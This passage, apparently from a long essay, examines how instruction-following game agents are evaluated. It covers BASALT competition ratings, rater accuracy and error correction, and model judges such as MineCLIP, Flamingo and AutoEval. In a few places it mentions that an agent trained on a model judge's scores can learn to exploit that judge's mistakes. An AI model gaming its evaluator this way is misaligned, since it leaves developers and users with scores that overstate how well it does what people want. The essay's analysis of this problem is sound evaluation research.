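| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | -0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third place) | 0.21 | 0.43 | -0.20 | -0.18 | 0.06 |
| Imitation baseline | -0.43 | -0.23 | -0.19 | -0.42 | -0.32 |
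| Agent acting at random | -1.80 | -1.29 | -1.14 | -1.16 | -1.35 |

The ranking is believable, with people far ahead and random play far behind. Both experts also co-wrote the paper, so they knew unusually well what the task descriptions meant. The scores are for programs from 2022 and are now out of date.

GoUp won by dividing each task between learned and hand-written parts. It trained image classifiers and detectors to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and wrote scripts for much of the rest. It built its house with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The rules allowed this, but it shows that a high rating on a known task is weak evidence that an agent can follow a new request.

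The first competition had a much closer finish. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the top three teams, and says that a second evaluation might well have ranked them differently. TrueSkill's uncertainty for one agent on one task was typically about 0.7 before normalising. Even if normalising reduced it to a quarter of that, the standard error of the difference between two teams' averages would be about 0.12, as large as the gap between first and third place.

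TrueSkill probably underestimates the uncertainty in its ratings. Its formulas treat every comparison as independent evidence about the agent, but the 2022 videos came from only about ten worlds per task. An agent that happened to start near an obvious cave would benefit each time a rater watched it there. As with repeated continuations in replayed scenarios, more judgments of the same few starting points don't show how the agent would do in a new world.

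### A waterfall in a poor spot

The extra questions on the form provide information that the overall ratings don't. On the waterfall task, GoUp scored 1.21, about halfway between the average agent and the better human, but this doesn't mean that it made a decent waterfall about half as often as a person.

*BEDD* reports that GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human players but did poorly on every other question, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. The agent had learned how to pour the water but had learned little about where a person would want it.

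GoUp's agent would have scored nearly as well as a person on a scripted check for new flowing water. Raters liked the human waterfalls better, and the overall rating reflected that preference but not the reasons for it. A developer who saw only the rating might have spent months making the agent pour water more reliably.

Similarly, in the cave task, GoUp's agent was reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have caves but often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was at fault, which is much more useful for improving the agent than a score of 0.31.

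These breakdowns rest on less evidence than the overall ratings because they use only the 394 comparisons between six selected agents across all four tasks. If spread evenly, those comparisons would include each agent about 33 times per task. That is enough to notice that an agent makes waterfalls but photographs them badly, though not to rank two agents that take similar pictures.

### Better than what?

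A rater can prefer an attempt that failed. A worker who judged the waterfall task wrote that one player couldn't climb the side of a mountain, while the other "didn't finish the tasks" but at least seemed to know how to move around. TrueSkill counts the second player's win the same as a win by a player who made a good waterfall.

Ratings could produce an equally orderly ranking if no agent ever completed the task. In 2021, the best agents clearly beat the baseline at finding caves but succeeded far less often than people. To know how likely an agent is to find a cave, evaluators need a success rate, which they can calculate from answers to the form's direct question, "Did this player find and enter a cave?"

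Including people and a random agent in the pool gives the scale reference points. GoUp's average rating is a little over halfway from the random agent's to the human experts'. The scale measures how often raters prefer one agent to another, so this doesn't mean that GoUp succeeded half as often as the experts. The distance to the experts is also hard to estimate. If an expert wins every match, we can tell only that the gap is large, and its estimated size depends largely on TrueSkill's prior.

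The scores also depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20, 25 and 30. The middle agent is average, so its normalised score is 0. If a human expert rated 45 joins the pool, the mean rises to 30 and the middle agent's score drops to about -0.53, though it plays as before. For this reason, Shah and colleagues warn in their retrospective against comparing scores from different years. The 2022 winner, with 0.73, was not necessarily better than the 2021 winner, with 0.67.

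A researcher can get around this by keeping some old agents in every new pool. *BEDD* includes the videos of all 17 agents, so raters can compare a new agent with the old ones. Only the new comparisons need raters, which saves money. The old agents keep the scale consistent, as long as the new raters judge in much the same way as the earlier ones.

TrueSkill treats a draw as evidence that two agents are about equally skilled, and a draw between two unrated agents can reduce the uncertainty more than a win does. But a rater may choose a draw because both players built good houses or because both wandered about and built nothing, and TrueSkill counts the two cases the same. In 2022, raters called a draw in 28% of comparisons on the cave task, 31% on the waterfall, and 44% on both the pen and the house. Milani and colleagues conclude in the 2022 retrospective that the agents were harder to tell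 apart on the pen and house tasks. That is likely, but the draws don't show whether the agents did similarly well or similarly badly.

The overall rate had been 80% in 2021. Better agents may explain part of the drop, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of hired contractors to a large pool of online workers, which they acknowledge could explain it.

### Several qualities in one number

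To choose the better player overall, a rater must weigh the location of a waterfall against the photograph, or the look of a house against a damaged fence. The description has no rule for this, so each rater decides how much each part matters. One worker preferred a player who had managed to build a house, despite noting that it used the wrong kind of block. Another might have put more weight on the village's style.

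Harm is especially hard to weigh because an agent that stands still or moves at random seldom does much damage. The form asked whether each player had damaged the village, and *BEDD* treats this as the one question on which random play should do well. A good answer on harm is therefore meaningful only for an agent that also attempted the task. An instructor who asks for a house presumably wants both the house and an intact village, and she can't tell from a single rating which of the two she will get.

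Averaging across tasks hides even more. In 2021, the winning team, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and between -0.23 and 0.15 on the other three. The second team, obsidian, scored 1.07 on caves and 1.00 on animal pens. KAIROS won because of its waterfall score and would have come fourth without that task. A user who wanted animals penned would have done better with the third-placed team, which scored 1.59 on that task.

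All three rating systems also assume that preferences form a consistent order. If raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. This can fail when there are several qualities to weigh. Take three invented agents and raters who always prefer the agent that does better on two of the three qualities:

| Agent | Waterfall | Location | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
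| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

B beats A on location and photograph, C beats B on waterfall and photograph, and A beats C on waterfall and location, so the preferences form a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, a rating system would give all three agents about the same score and predict even odds for any pair, even though raters agree on which agent is better in each pair.

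Real preferences are unlikely to be this neat, and circles are unlikely when there is a clear overall order, such as experts, then programs, then random play. They are more plausible among agents of similar quality with different strengths, such as the top three of 2021. Researchers with the individual results can check for circles by comparing how often A beat B with how often the ratings predict it would. A large mismatch on some pairs would mean that one number isn't enough, and that separate ratings for location, photograph and so on would describe the agents better.

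### Whose intent does the rater judge?

The raters compared videos with a description that the organisers had written months before, and the person who wrote it didn't judge the result. The description includes several conditions that an ordinary instructor would leave unsaid, such as leaving existing pens and farms alone, not attacking villagers and putting a gate in the fence. Stating these conditions makes the raters' task more uniform, but it also removes much of what makes intent hard to follow.

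A fixed description can also become outdated. In 2021, the player could take the picture by throwing a snowball. In 2022, agents took it by ending the episode instead, but the description given to raters still gave the snowball method. A separate question on the form asked whether the player had ended the video facing its own waterfall, which probably prevented most of the confusion. But a rater who relied on the description might still have looked for a snowball.

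In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues accept that raters might overlook things the organisers cared about. They tell participants to aim for what the raters will like, and say that the mismatch doesn't matter in a competition, though it would in real use. That is reasonable for awarding prizes, but anyone who uses the ratings as evidence that an agent follows intent has to show separately that the raters want what the person giving the instruction wants.

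In a live version, the instructor would make one request, watch two agents attempt it from the same starting point, and pick the one that did what she meant. Her choice would reflect conditions she had in mind but didn't state. But she would learn what was possible from the first attempt before seeing the second, so the agents' order would need to vary.

### Can raters compare open-ended episodes?

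When DeepMind's researchers collected feedback in the Playhouse, they asked people to mark moments of progress and error within a single recording rather than compare recordings in pairs. They argued that open-ended episodes are too different from one another to compare. One recording might show an agent fetching a cup, and another might show an agent answering a question about a lamp. A rater who prefers the first may just think that fetching is harder.

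BASALT avoids the worst of this problem because both agents have the same task and start in the same world, so neither gets an easier request or a village with more sheep nearby. The replayed scenarios in DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite would match conditions more closely, since the agents would also share the room, the conversation so far and the exact wording of the request. A rater could watch two agents continue the same scenario and choose between them.

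However, two attempts that start in the same place with the same materials can still end very differently. After five minutes, one agent may have built a sturdy pen with no animals in it, while the other has led two pigs to a gap in a half-finished fence. The rater must then decide which attempt is better. Short tasks such as lifting a cube leave less room for attempts to diverge, but a scripted detector or a simple pass-or-fail judgment often already works for those.

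Draw rates were highest for the pen and the house, the two tasks with the most parts, which fits this pattern. It fits equally well with the organisers' explanation that the agents were too similar. We can't separate the two explanations using the 2022 form, because its overall question offered only the left player, the right player or a draw. Replacing the draw with "equally good", "both failed" and "can't compare" would show how often raters are unable to choose because the attempts are too different.

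## How reliable are the human judges?

Apart from scripted detectors, every method so far depends on a person watching and judging the agent. People overlook things, apply rules too strictly and disagree about details, such as whether a cushion is pink. Researchers can measure the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with answers settled in advance, and their agreement by comparing their verdicts with one another.

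### Accuracy and agreement

The plain share of correct verdicts can flatter a careless rater. If 80 of 100 videos show successes, someone who passes everything without watching is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the rater's accuracy on successes and on failures:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Here $a$ is the share of true successes that the rater passes, and $b$ is the share of true failures that the rater fails. The careless rater has an $a$ of 100% and a $b$ of 0%, so their balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing.

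*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that raters for DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite (STS) reached close to 90% accuracy. To detect drops in quality, the researchers use software that randomly mixes reference episodes, which are recordings with known correct verdicts, into the raters' ordinary work. Checking one person takes a fair number of these episodes. For a rater who is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 6.7 points after 20 episodes and 3 points after 100, so a drop to 80% could easily go unnoticed at first.

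Presumably one of the researchers, rather than the person who gave the instruction, decided which verdicts were correct. The 90% therefore shows how well raters match that researcher's reading of the request, and the raters and the researcher may both have misread what the instructor wanted.

Agreement can be measured without known answers. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of how household robots handle social situations, gives an example. Three annotators independently scored 50 items. All three agreed on 45 of them, and any two agreed 93.3% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, which a statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for:

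$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the annotators had assigned the same mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The annotators' kappa was 0.86, which implies a chance agreement of about 52%.

These annotators had a written rubric. In one episode, a resident has told the robot in confidence that a friend plans to stay, and another resident asks about it. The robot should neither reveal nor deny the visit. Because the rubric already defined good behaviour, the annotators had less to interpret than a rater who sees only a typed request, so I expect lower agreement in the Playhouse.

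If the three annotators made mistakes independently, unanimous agreement on 90% of items would mean that each was right about 97% of the time. But a mistake that all three made would still count as agreement.

### A hundred failed human attempts

DeepMind's researchers also had people attempt the STS scenarios in the agent's place, and the average player passed only about 73% of them. To find out why, they reviewed a random sample of 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures.

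| Source of the failure | What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was imprecise or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
| Judging | Rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| Judging | Rater applied the criteria too rigidly | 15 |
| Judging | Case was ambiguous | 15 |

The players were responsible for 59 of the failures, and the other 41 came from the judging. Most of the ambiguous cases involved colours, especially shades of pink and off-white, or the number of objects in a room when some were out of sight. Rigid raters failed people for typing an unnecessary chat message, or for making a row of potted plants with the plants lying on their sides.

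The average player fell 27 points short of a perfect score. If judging errors caused 41% of the failures, they account for $0.41 \times 27 \approx 11$ of those points, and the players' true score was about 84%. This assumes that the sample represents human failures in general, that all 41 attempts should have passed, and that raters never passed an attempt that had failed.

With 100 attempts, the 41% has a standard error of about 5 points, so judging could plausibly account for 8 to 14 points. Probably not all 41 deserved to pass, because an instructor who asks for a row of plants may well want them upright. Counting only the 11 plain mistakes would reduce judging's share to 3 points. Raters surely also passed some failed attempts, which would lower the players' true score but couldn't be found by reviewing only marked failures.

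The researchers add that expert players can get close to 100%. This is hard to reconcile with raters wrongly failing one success in ten, which would limit even a perfect player to about 90%. Most likely, the raters' mistakes cluster on borderline attempts, such as the sideways plants, which experts rarely make. An agent with tidy movements would then score higher both because it completes more tasks and because raters are less likely to fail it wrongly.

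### What judge error does to a score

If an agent's true success rate is $p$, imperfect raters will report a different rate, $q$:

$$q = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)$$

The first term covers the successes that raters correctly pass, and the second covers the failures they pass by mistake. If raters judge both successes and failures correctly 90% of the time, this becomes $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$. A true success rate of 80% is then measured as 74%, and a true 95% as 86%. The gap between the two agents shrinks by a fifth, from 15 points to 12, as does the gap between any other pair. An agent that never succeeds scores 10%.

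A researcher who knows $a$ and $b$ can reverse the calculation:

$$p = \frac{q + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

A score of 74% gives $(0.74 + 0.90 - 1)/0.80 = 0.80$, which is correct. But balanced accuracy is the average of $a$ and $b$, and different pairs with the same average can produce different scores. Every rater in this table has a balanced accuracy of 90%.

| Raters' accuracy | True 80% reads as | True 95% reads as | Gap |
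|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on successes, 90% on failures | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| 85% on successes, 95% on failures | 69% | 81% | 12 points |
| 95% on successes, 85% on failures | 79% | 91% | 12 points |

The gap is the same in every row because it depends only on the sum of $a$ and $b$. So the balanced accuracy that DeepMind published is enough to correct the difference between two agents, but researchers need to publish both $a$ and $b$ to establish how often either agent succeeds.

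Dividing by 0.8 to correct the score also increases its standard error by a quarter, even if $a$ and $b$ are known exactly. DeepMind's researchers conclude from the 90% that rating errors add little variance. That is reasonable for random scatter, but the errors also shrink gaps, and rating more videos won't remove that bias.

The formula assumes that raters are equally accurate for every agent, but the experts' scores give reason to doubt this. Raters need more care to notice that a purposeful agent has done the wrong thing, such as touching the wrong candle to a cushion, than to fail an agent that stands facing a wall. They may therefore be too lenient with skilful agents. Researchers could check this by including videos of each agent among the reference episodes and estimating $a$ and $b$ separately for each agent.

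### Five raters instead of one

Abi Raad and colleagues typically collected ratings of each video from five different judges, as the *SIMA 2* team later did, because raters don't always agree. Suppose that each rater is right 90% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that the researchers take the majority verdict. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

$$10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 + 5(0.9)^4(0.1) + (0.9)^5 \approx 0.991$$

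or about 99%. With three raters it would be about 97%.

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters share. In the 2020 recording described earlier, the instructor asked for "the object next to the magenta table", probably meaning a toy aeroplane, and the solver lifted a keyboard. Five raters would probably all pass this, because they would see the solver lift an object beside the table. Suppose that raters share a wrong reading on 5% of videos, and that independent mistakes on the rest bring each rater's overall accuracy down to 90%. A majority of five would then be right about 95% of the time, and a majority of fifty would do no better.

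When the raters split three to two, the instruction may have two reasonable readings. Researchers who keep each rater's verdict can find these instructions and either rewrite them or report them separately.

Rating each video five times also leaves less time to watch other videos. Suppose a team can collect 1,000 ratings for an agent with a true success rate of 70%, and its raters are right 90% of the time. Rating 1,000 independent attempts once each and correcting for rater error gives a standard error of about 1.9 points. Rating 200 attempts five times each gives about 3.2 points. To estimate an average score, the team should therefore choose more attempts over more ratings per attempt, provided it knows its raters' accuracy and can produce the attempts easily.

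Commercial games load slowly, so Abi Raad and colleagues ran only one episode per task in these games for each training run. That gave them good reason to make sure each episode was judged correctly. For Playhouse, DeepMind had plenty of recordings and usually asked only one rater to mark each episode for training. The average was 1.2 raters per episode, according to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

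### The rules given to raters

Whether a rater is accurate depends on the rule for what counts as success. SIMA's judges had played the game they were judging for at least 16 hours, often over several weeks. This experience helps with instructions like "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing", where a newcomer might not recognise the right menu. The judges also applied the strict rule described earlier, which fails any attempt that begins with an irrelevant action. Under this rule, they failed the expert who opened the starship menu before recharging a beam, and apparently also another player who was told to "mine oxygen" and entered analysis mode after scanning.

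In its review of the STS, DeepMind treated a similar kind of strictness as rater error. A rater who fails a player for typing a needless chat message would be too rigid by that review's standards, but might be following instructions in the SIMA evaluation. Raters on two teams could therefore give the same video opposite verdicts and still score well on their own team's reference episodes.

SIMA's strictness about irrelevant actions, like the penalty for touching distractor objects, stops agents that try everything from passing by luck. It also makes sense in a survival game, where an agent that browses menus while a monster approaches is a poor companion. But an instructor who asks for a beam to be recharged would hardly notice an extra menu that was open for a second. She would be more likely to object if the irrelevant action used up scarce materials, caused a long wait or broke a lamp.

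The rule is therefore a better test of whether the agent understood the request than of whether the person got what she wanted. Like the STS rule of marking the first success, it also ignores everything that happens after the task is complete, including any damage.

Raters could instead record whether the agent completed the task and, separately, whether it did anything else that an instructor would probably mind. Researchers could then calculate strict and lenient scores from the same videos and see whether the ranking of agents depends on which score they use.

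### Screening crowd workers

The online workers who judged the 2022 BASALT competition came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Milani and colleagues admitted only people who had completed at least 10,000 tasks there, with an acceptance rate of at least 99%. Candidates then took a short multiple-choice quiz on *Minecraft*, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. They needed to get 65% of the checkboxes right to pass, and someone ticking boxes at random would get about half right. In the instructions, the researchers also asked for at least five hours of experience with the game.

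This screening tests whether someone is a reliable worker and knows the basics of the game, but not whether they can judge a waterfall. The organisers later removed the answers of workers who didn't meet their standards, for example by giving the same answer to every task.

They also recommend checking the scores of the agent that acts at random, which should be poor on everything except avoiding harm. The random agent works somewhat like a reference episode. If raters often prefer it to a human expert, they probably aren't watching. But this check wouldn't catch attentive raters who misunderstood the task, since they would also rank the random agent last.

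Workers averaged about five minutes per comparison, although the organisers had expected fifteen. Experienced players may be quick to see which of two attempts is better, or some workers may have skipped through the videos. Including pairs in which one attempt was known to be better would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The form may also have influenced the verdicts, because it asked raters which player seemed more human-like shortly before asking which was better overall. One worker justified a choice partly by saying that the other player "behaved like a bot". An agent that builds a good pen with jerky movements might lose votes, though an instructor who wanted the pen might not care how the agent moved. SIMA's judges, by contrast, didn't know that some of their videos showed human players, so they were less likely to apply a different standard to people.

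### Comparing agents with people

Human scores depend on how hard a test is and how strictly the raters judge it. Expert human players scored only 60% on SIMA's *No Man's Sky* tasks, and Abi Raad and colleagues think 100% may be unattainable because judges disagree about ambiguous tasks. The gap between an agent's score and 100% may therefore overstate how much it has left to learn.

Human scores also depend on whether the players attempt the task. In a quarter of the human failures that the researchers reviewed in the STS, the player did nothing. If this holds for human failures in general, it accounts for about 7 of the 27 points that human players lost. An agent could therefore outscore the average player partly by attempting every task. The same caution applies to DeepMind's tower-building agent, which scored higher than people on its own test suite.

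Time limits also matter, since some of SIMA 2's tasks allow only three seconds. Under these limits, SIMA 2 scored close to experienced players on both the automatically graded tasks and those that people judged. Lifting the limits raised the players' scores, substantially in combat, and the team treats these higher scores as a rough upper bound.

In a hypothetical case, an agent passes 60% of tasks, while people pass 65% with the time limits and 85% without them. The agent then reaches 92% of the human score with limits, but only 71% of the human score without them. The time limits are appropriate for testing whether an agent can react as quickly as a player must. But an instructor who says "open the map" will usually be content if it takes five seconds instead of three, so the human scores without limits are the better comparison for measuring whether an agent follows intent.

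For games that SIMA 2 had never played, the team recruited people who had never played them either. On their first attempts, these players passed about 32% of 25 tasks in the Viking game *ASKA* and 19% of the *Minecraft* tasks mentioned earlier. The team used only first attempts because people learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. A person's score could be far higher by the end of an afternoon, so "human level" in a new game means little unless researchers also report how long the people had played.

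The SIMA 2 team warns against reading too much into direct comparisons between agents and people, because they tend to fail differently. People were more likely to run out of time, while agents explored badly. A person who runs out of time on the way to the right building has usually understood the request, but it is harder to tell whether an agent searching the wrong part of the map has. Equal success rates could therefore hide a considerable difference in how well people and agents follow intent.

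### Would the instructor agree?

Reference episodes and agreement scores compare raters with researchers or with each other. For measuring intent, it is more important to compare the instructor's verdict on an attempt with the verdicts of people who watch it afterwards. No published study seems to do this for game agents, though one may exist in a neighbouring field under another name.

The available evidence is indirect. In DeepMind's live tests, instructors passed human solvers about 96% of the time, while STS raters passed the average player 73% of the time. The instructors may have been more forgiving, or they may have known that an odd-looking result was what they wanted. But much of the 23-point gap could come from differences between the tests. The requests were different, the STS had a fixed time limit, and people may be less likely to sit idle when a partner is waiting. The gap is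 therefore not an estimate of how far raters and instructors disagree.

The closest comparison is the 7% error rate in the rewards derived from CerealBar leaders' button presses. But those presses were hurried reactions during play, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a considered judgment would differ from an onlooker's.

DeepMind's live sessions could supply most of the material for a proper study, since an instructor has already judged each attempt. Researchers could take recordings of a few hundred attempts and show each one to five raters, without revealing the instructor's verdict. If all five passed an attempt that the instructor had failed, she probably had a condition in mind that she hadn't typed. If all five failed one she had passed, she may have missed something or decided that she didn't mind.

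Some instructors should also judge their own recordings again a week later, because the same person's scores vary between sessions. A rater can't be expected to agree with an instructor more closely than the instructor agrees with her own earlier scores.

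## Can a model replace the human judge?

Raters can't watch every attempt an agent makes while it learns by trial and error, so researchers have built model judges that score a recording against its instruction. On simple tasks with clearly visible results, the best of these judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. They are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks and small details, and an agent trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

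A model judge replaces a human rater and works from the typed request and the video, so it can't tell any better than a rater which cup the instructor had in mind.

### Learning from marks of progress

DeepMind built a model judge and used it to train the agent that instructors later passed 89% of the time in live play. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people watched recorded Playhouse episodes and marked when the solver made progress or went wrong. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode.

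The raters' instructions counted picking up the requested duck as progress, and wandering into the wrong room or knocking over other objects as errors. The marks can therefore capture conditions that an instructor never typed, such as not knocking over a lamp.

The judge, called a reward model, assigns a number $U_t$, the utility, to everything the agent has observed up to time $t$. Training compares an earlier moment, 1, with a later moment, 2, in the same episode. The quantity to minimise depends on the marks between them:

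$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_2 - U_1) & \text{if all the marks are positive} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_1 - U_2) & \text{if all the marks are negative} \\ C\,(U_2 - U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $C$ sets the weight of the third case. The researchers ignore pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The first two cases use the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, but they compare two moments in one recording instead of two agents. If a rater marked progress, the loss is about 0.26 when the utility rises by 1.2 and about 1.46 when it falls by 1.2. The third case keeps the utility steady while nothing worth marking happens.

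The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, so the rewards for an episode add up to the total change:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U_T - U_0$$

Suppose the utility starts at 0 and reaches 1.5 when the agent picks up the white cup. It drops to 0.7 when the agent knocks over the lamp, then rises to 2.2 when the cup is on the table. The rewards are +1.5, −0.8 and +1.5, which add up to a score of 2.2. If the agent had not knocked over the lamp, it would have scored 3.0.

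This score has no natural threshold for success, because training determines only how scores differ within an episode. A gain of 2.2 for fetching a cup may not mean the same as a gain of 2.2 for building a tower. The reward model is therefore better suited to training an agent than to reporting a success rate, and DeepMind used it that way. People judged the finished agent, both live and in replayed scenarios, so its published success rates don't depend on the model's accuracy.

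A reward model could also learn to recognise competent movement and ignore the words. To discourage this, the researchers altered about a third of the training episodes by swapping in another episode's instruction or another reply from the solver. The behaviour still looked purposeful but usually no longer fitted the request, and the model had to learn to score it as wrong.

The researchers warn that such a model gives useful judgments only for behaviour similar to what people have marked. As the agent improves, it does new things, and people have to mark those too. For the tower-building agent, the team collected 55,000 episodes with the original agent, then another 66,000 with the improved one, and updated the reward model each time.

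When marking, raters also favour progress they can see immediately. An agent building a tower may need to remove the top block to put a wider one underneath. If raters have often marked dismantling as an error, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to finish the tower.

### MineCLIP

Another early judge, MineCLIP, needed no marks. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained it on 640,000 short clips from YouTube videos of *Minecraft*, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. The model learned to give matching clips and sentences a high score and mismatched ones a low score. To judge an attempt, it scores 16 frames at a time against the goal, such as "dig a hole". The researchers averaged these scores over the attempt and passed it if the average was above a threshold.

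They reported agreement with people as an F1 score, which ignores correctly rejected failures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of successes that the judge passes, $FP$ the failures it passes, and $FN$ the successes it fails. On four simple tasks, including digging a hole and finding an ocean, MineCLIP scored between 97 and 100 out of 100. On "build a house", its better version scored 63.7. This is poor, because a judge that passed everything would score 66.7 on an even mix of successes and failures.

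MineCLIP, which is now mainly of historical interest, provided the scores used to train agents on the four simple tasks and then measured how often those agents succeeded. By that measure, one agent laid carpet successfully 97.6% of the time. MineCLIP had closely matched people's judgments on a set of recordings, but that doesn't guarantee it would match them for an agent trained to raise its score.

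### Training a model to answer yes or no

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated judging as question answering. They asked Flamingo, a DeepMind model that produces text from images and text, questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They trained it further on 546,887 Playhouse recordings that raters had judged, including attempts at the scenarios in the Standardised Test Suite.

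The software cuts each recording into clips of about seven seconds and shows the model eight frames from each. If the model answers yes for any clip, the whole attempt passes, so each additional clip gives a failed attempt another chance to pass by mistake. If the model wrongly passes 5% of clips and its mistakes are independent, a failed attempt with three clips has about a 14% chance of passing.

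The researchers compared Flamingo with a detector that another team had designed specifically for the Playhouse. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Test recordings | Purpose-built detector | Flamingo after training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and agents, new attempts | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters scored about 88% on the same measure, because they sometimes disagreed with one another. Flamingo came close to that on familiar tasks, even when the agents were new. On new tasks, it did only a little better than chance, and the purpose-built detector did no better than chance. These tasks included arranging objects in a square, when the training data had only arcs and triangles, and hitting a candle with a pillow, when the training data never used the word "hit".

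This drop in accuracy makes agents much harder to compare. As with human raters, errors shrink the measured gap between two agents to $a + b - 1$ times the true gap, where $a$ and $b$ are the judge's accuracies on successes and failures. A true gap of 10 points would be measured as 7 points at a balanced accuracy of 85%, but as only 1.9 points at 59.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

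Without the extra training, Flamingo was close to chance even on familiar tasks. Current general models are far better, and trained detectors have also improved, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases persists in robotics. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes, all from one model of robot arm. *FailBench* (2026), which covers 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, found that specially trained detectors usually did worse than both general models and the models they had started from. A lab that tests one agent in one game may benefit from training its own judge, but a general model is probably safer for a suite that keeps adding games and requests.

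### Prompting a general model

A researcher can also give a general model the video, the instruction and a written rubric, without training it. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a judge of this kind for *Minecraft*, called AutoEval. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then receives every 30th frame of the video, cites evidence for each heading, and gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

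The researchers tested AutoEval on pairs of attempts at the same task, with expert *Minecraft* players choosing the better attempt in each pair. AutoEval got an F1 score of 84.0 for task progress, compared with MineCLIP's 34.6. AutoEval scored 100 on exploring and survival tasks but only 62 on crafting, where success can depend on a small icon in a menu.

The paper's headline figure of 91.5% agreement is an average over all six headings, and it is higher than the figure for task progress, the heading closest to intent. It also comes from only 236 pairs in which people preferred one attempt. The researchers removed pairs that people called a tie or "both are bad", which leaves out many close calls.

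In a separate test, people and AutoEval scored single attempts. Their scores for task progress had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.83 between two people. That is a strong result for a 2024 model, but a correlation doesn't change if the judge adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't show whether the judge passes the right number of attempts.

*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) splits the judging between a model and a fixed rule. A fairly small video model lists timestamped events in the recording, such as a higher score or a new area. The rule then converts the list into one of five levels of progress. A person can check each claimed event against the video, which is easier than disputing an overall impression. The method let the researchers score play in 5,734 games that have no common scoring system.

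On 60 videos, the model judge was within one level of a human annotator 90.4% of the time, and two humans were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. This is a lenient standard on a five-level scale, since two people choosing levels at random would meet it 52% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.624 for the six annotators and 0.605 with the judge added. The judge therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as another person might have, but the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The games also had no instructor, so these results apply to judging progress rather than intent.

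### Where the mistakes fall

A model judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to detect. In *FailBench*, the models were almost perfect when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks that depended on whether two parts had made contact. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of how researchers test programs that control robots, puts the best overall result on FailBench at 77%. A model judging a game is likely to have the same trouble with a fence gate that is nearly shut, or a cup that the agent is still holding just above the table.

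When the evidence was ambiguous, the *FailBench* models tended to predict success. Other judges are too strict. *OSCAR* (2026) gives GPT-5 an instruction and 32 frames of a robot at work. On 100 clips labelled by humans, GPT-5 rejected 90% of the failures but recognised only 66% of the successes. With those error rates, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 55%. The size and direction of the error can change with the model, prompt and task, so researchers have to measure both again for each new test.

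*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the mistakes models make when judging phone assistants, and most of its categories would apply to games. Judges wrongly pass an attempt because the final screen looks right, because the agent did only part of the task, or because they missed a condition such as "nearest". In the Playhouse, a judge might pass an agent that put the wrong cup near the instructor when she had asked for the white one. Judges wrongly fail an attempt when they rely too much on the last frame, or when the change doesn't show on screen. For example, an agent that stored wood in a chest and closed the lid might fail because the last frame shows no wood.

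Where a program can check the result, it is usually better than a video judge. *SWE-Game* (2026) tests games written by coding agents and compares both kinds of judge with human labels on 1,200 statements about how the games work. Programmed checks had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, and the video judge about 78.4%. The video judge missed roughly a quarter of the defects, while the programs missed about 6%. But a program could check these statements, so the comparison is weak evidence for how the judges would do on requests like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot".

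### SIMA 2's judge and the ASKA experiment

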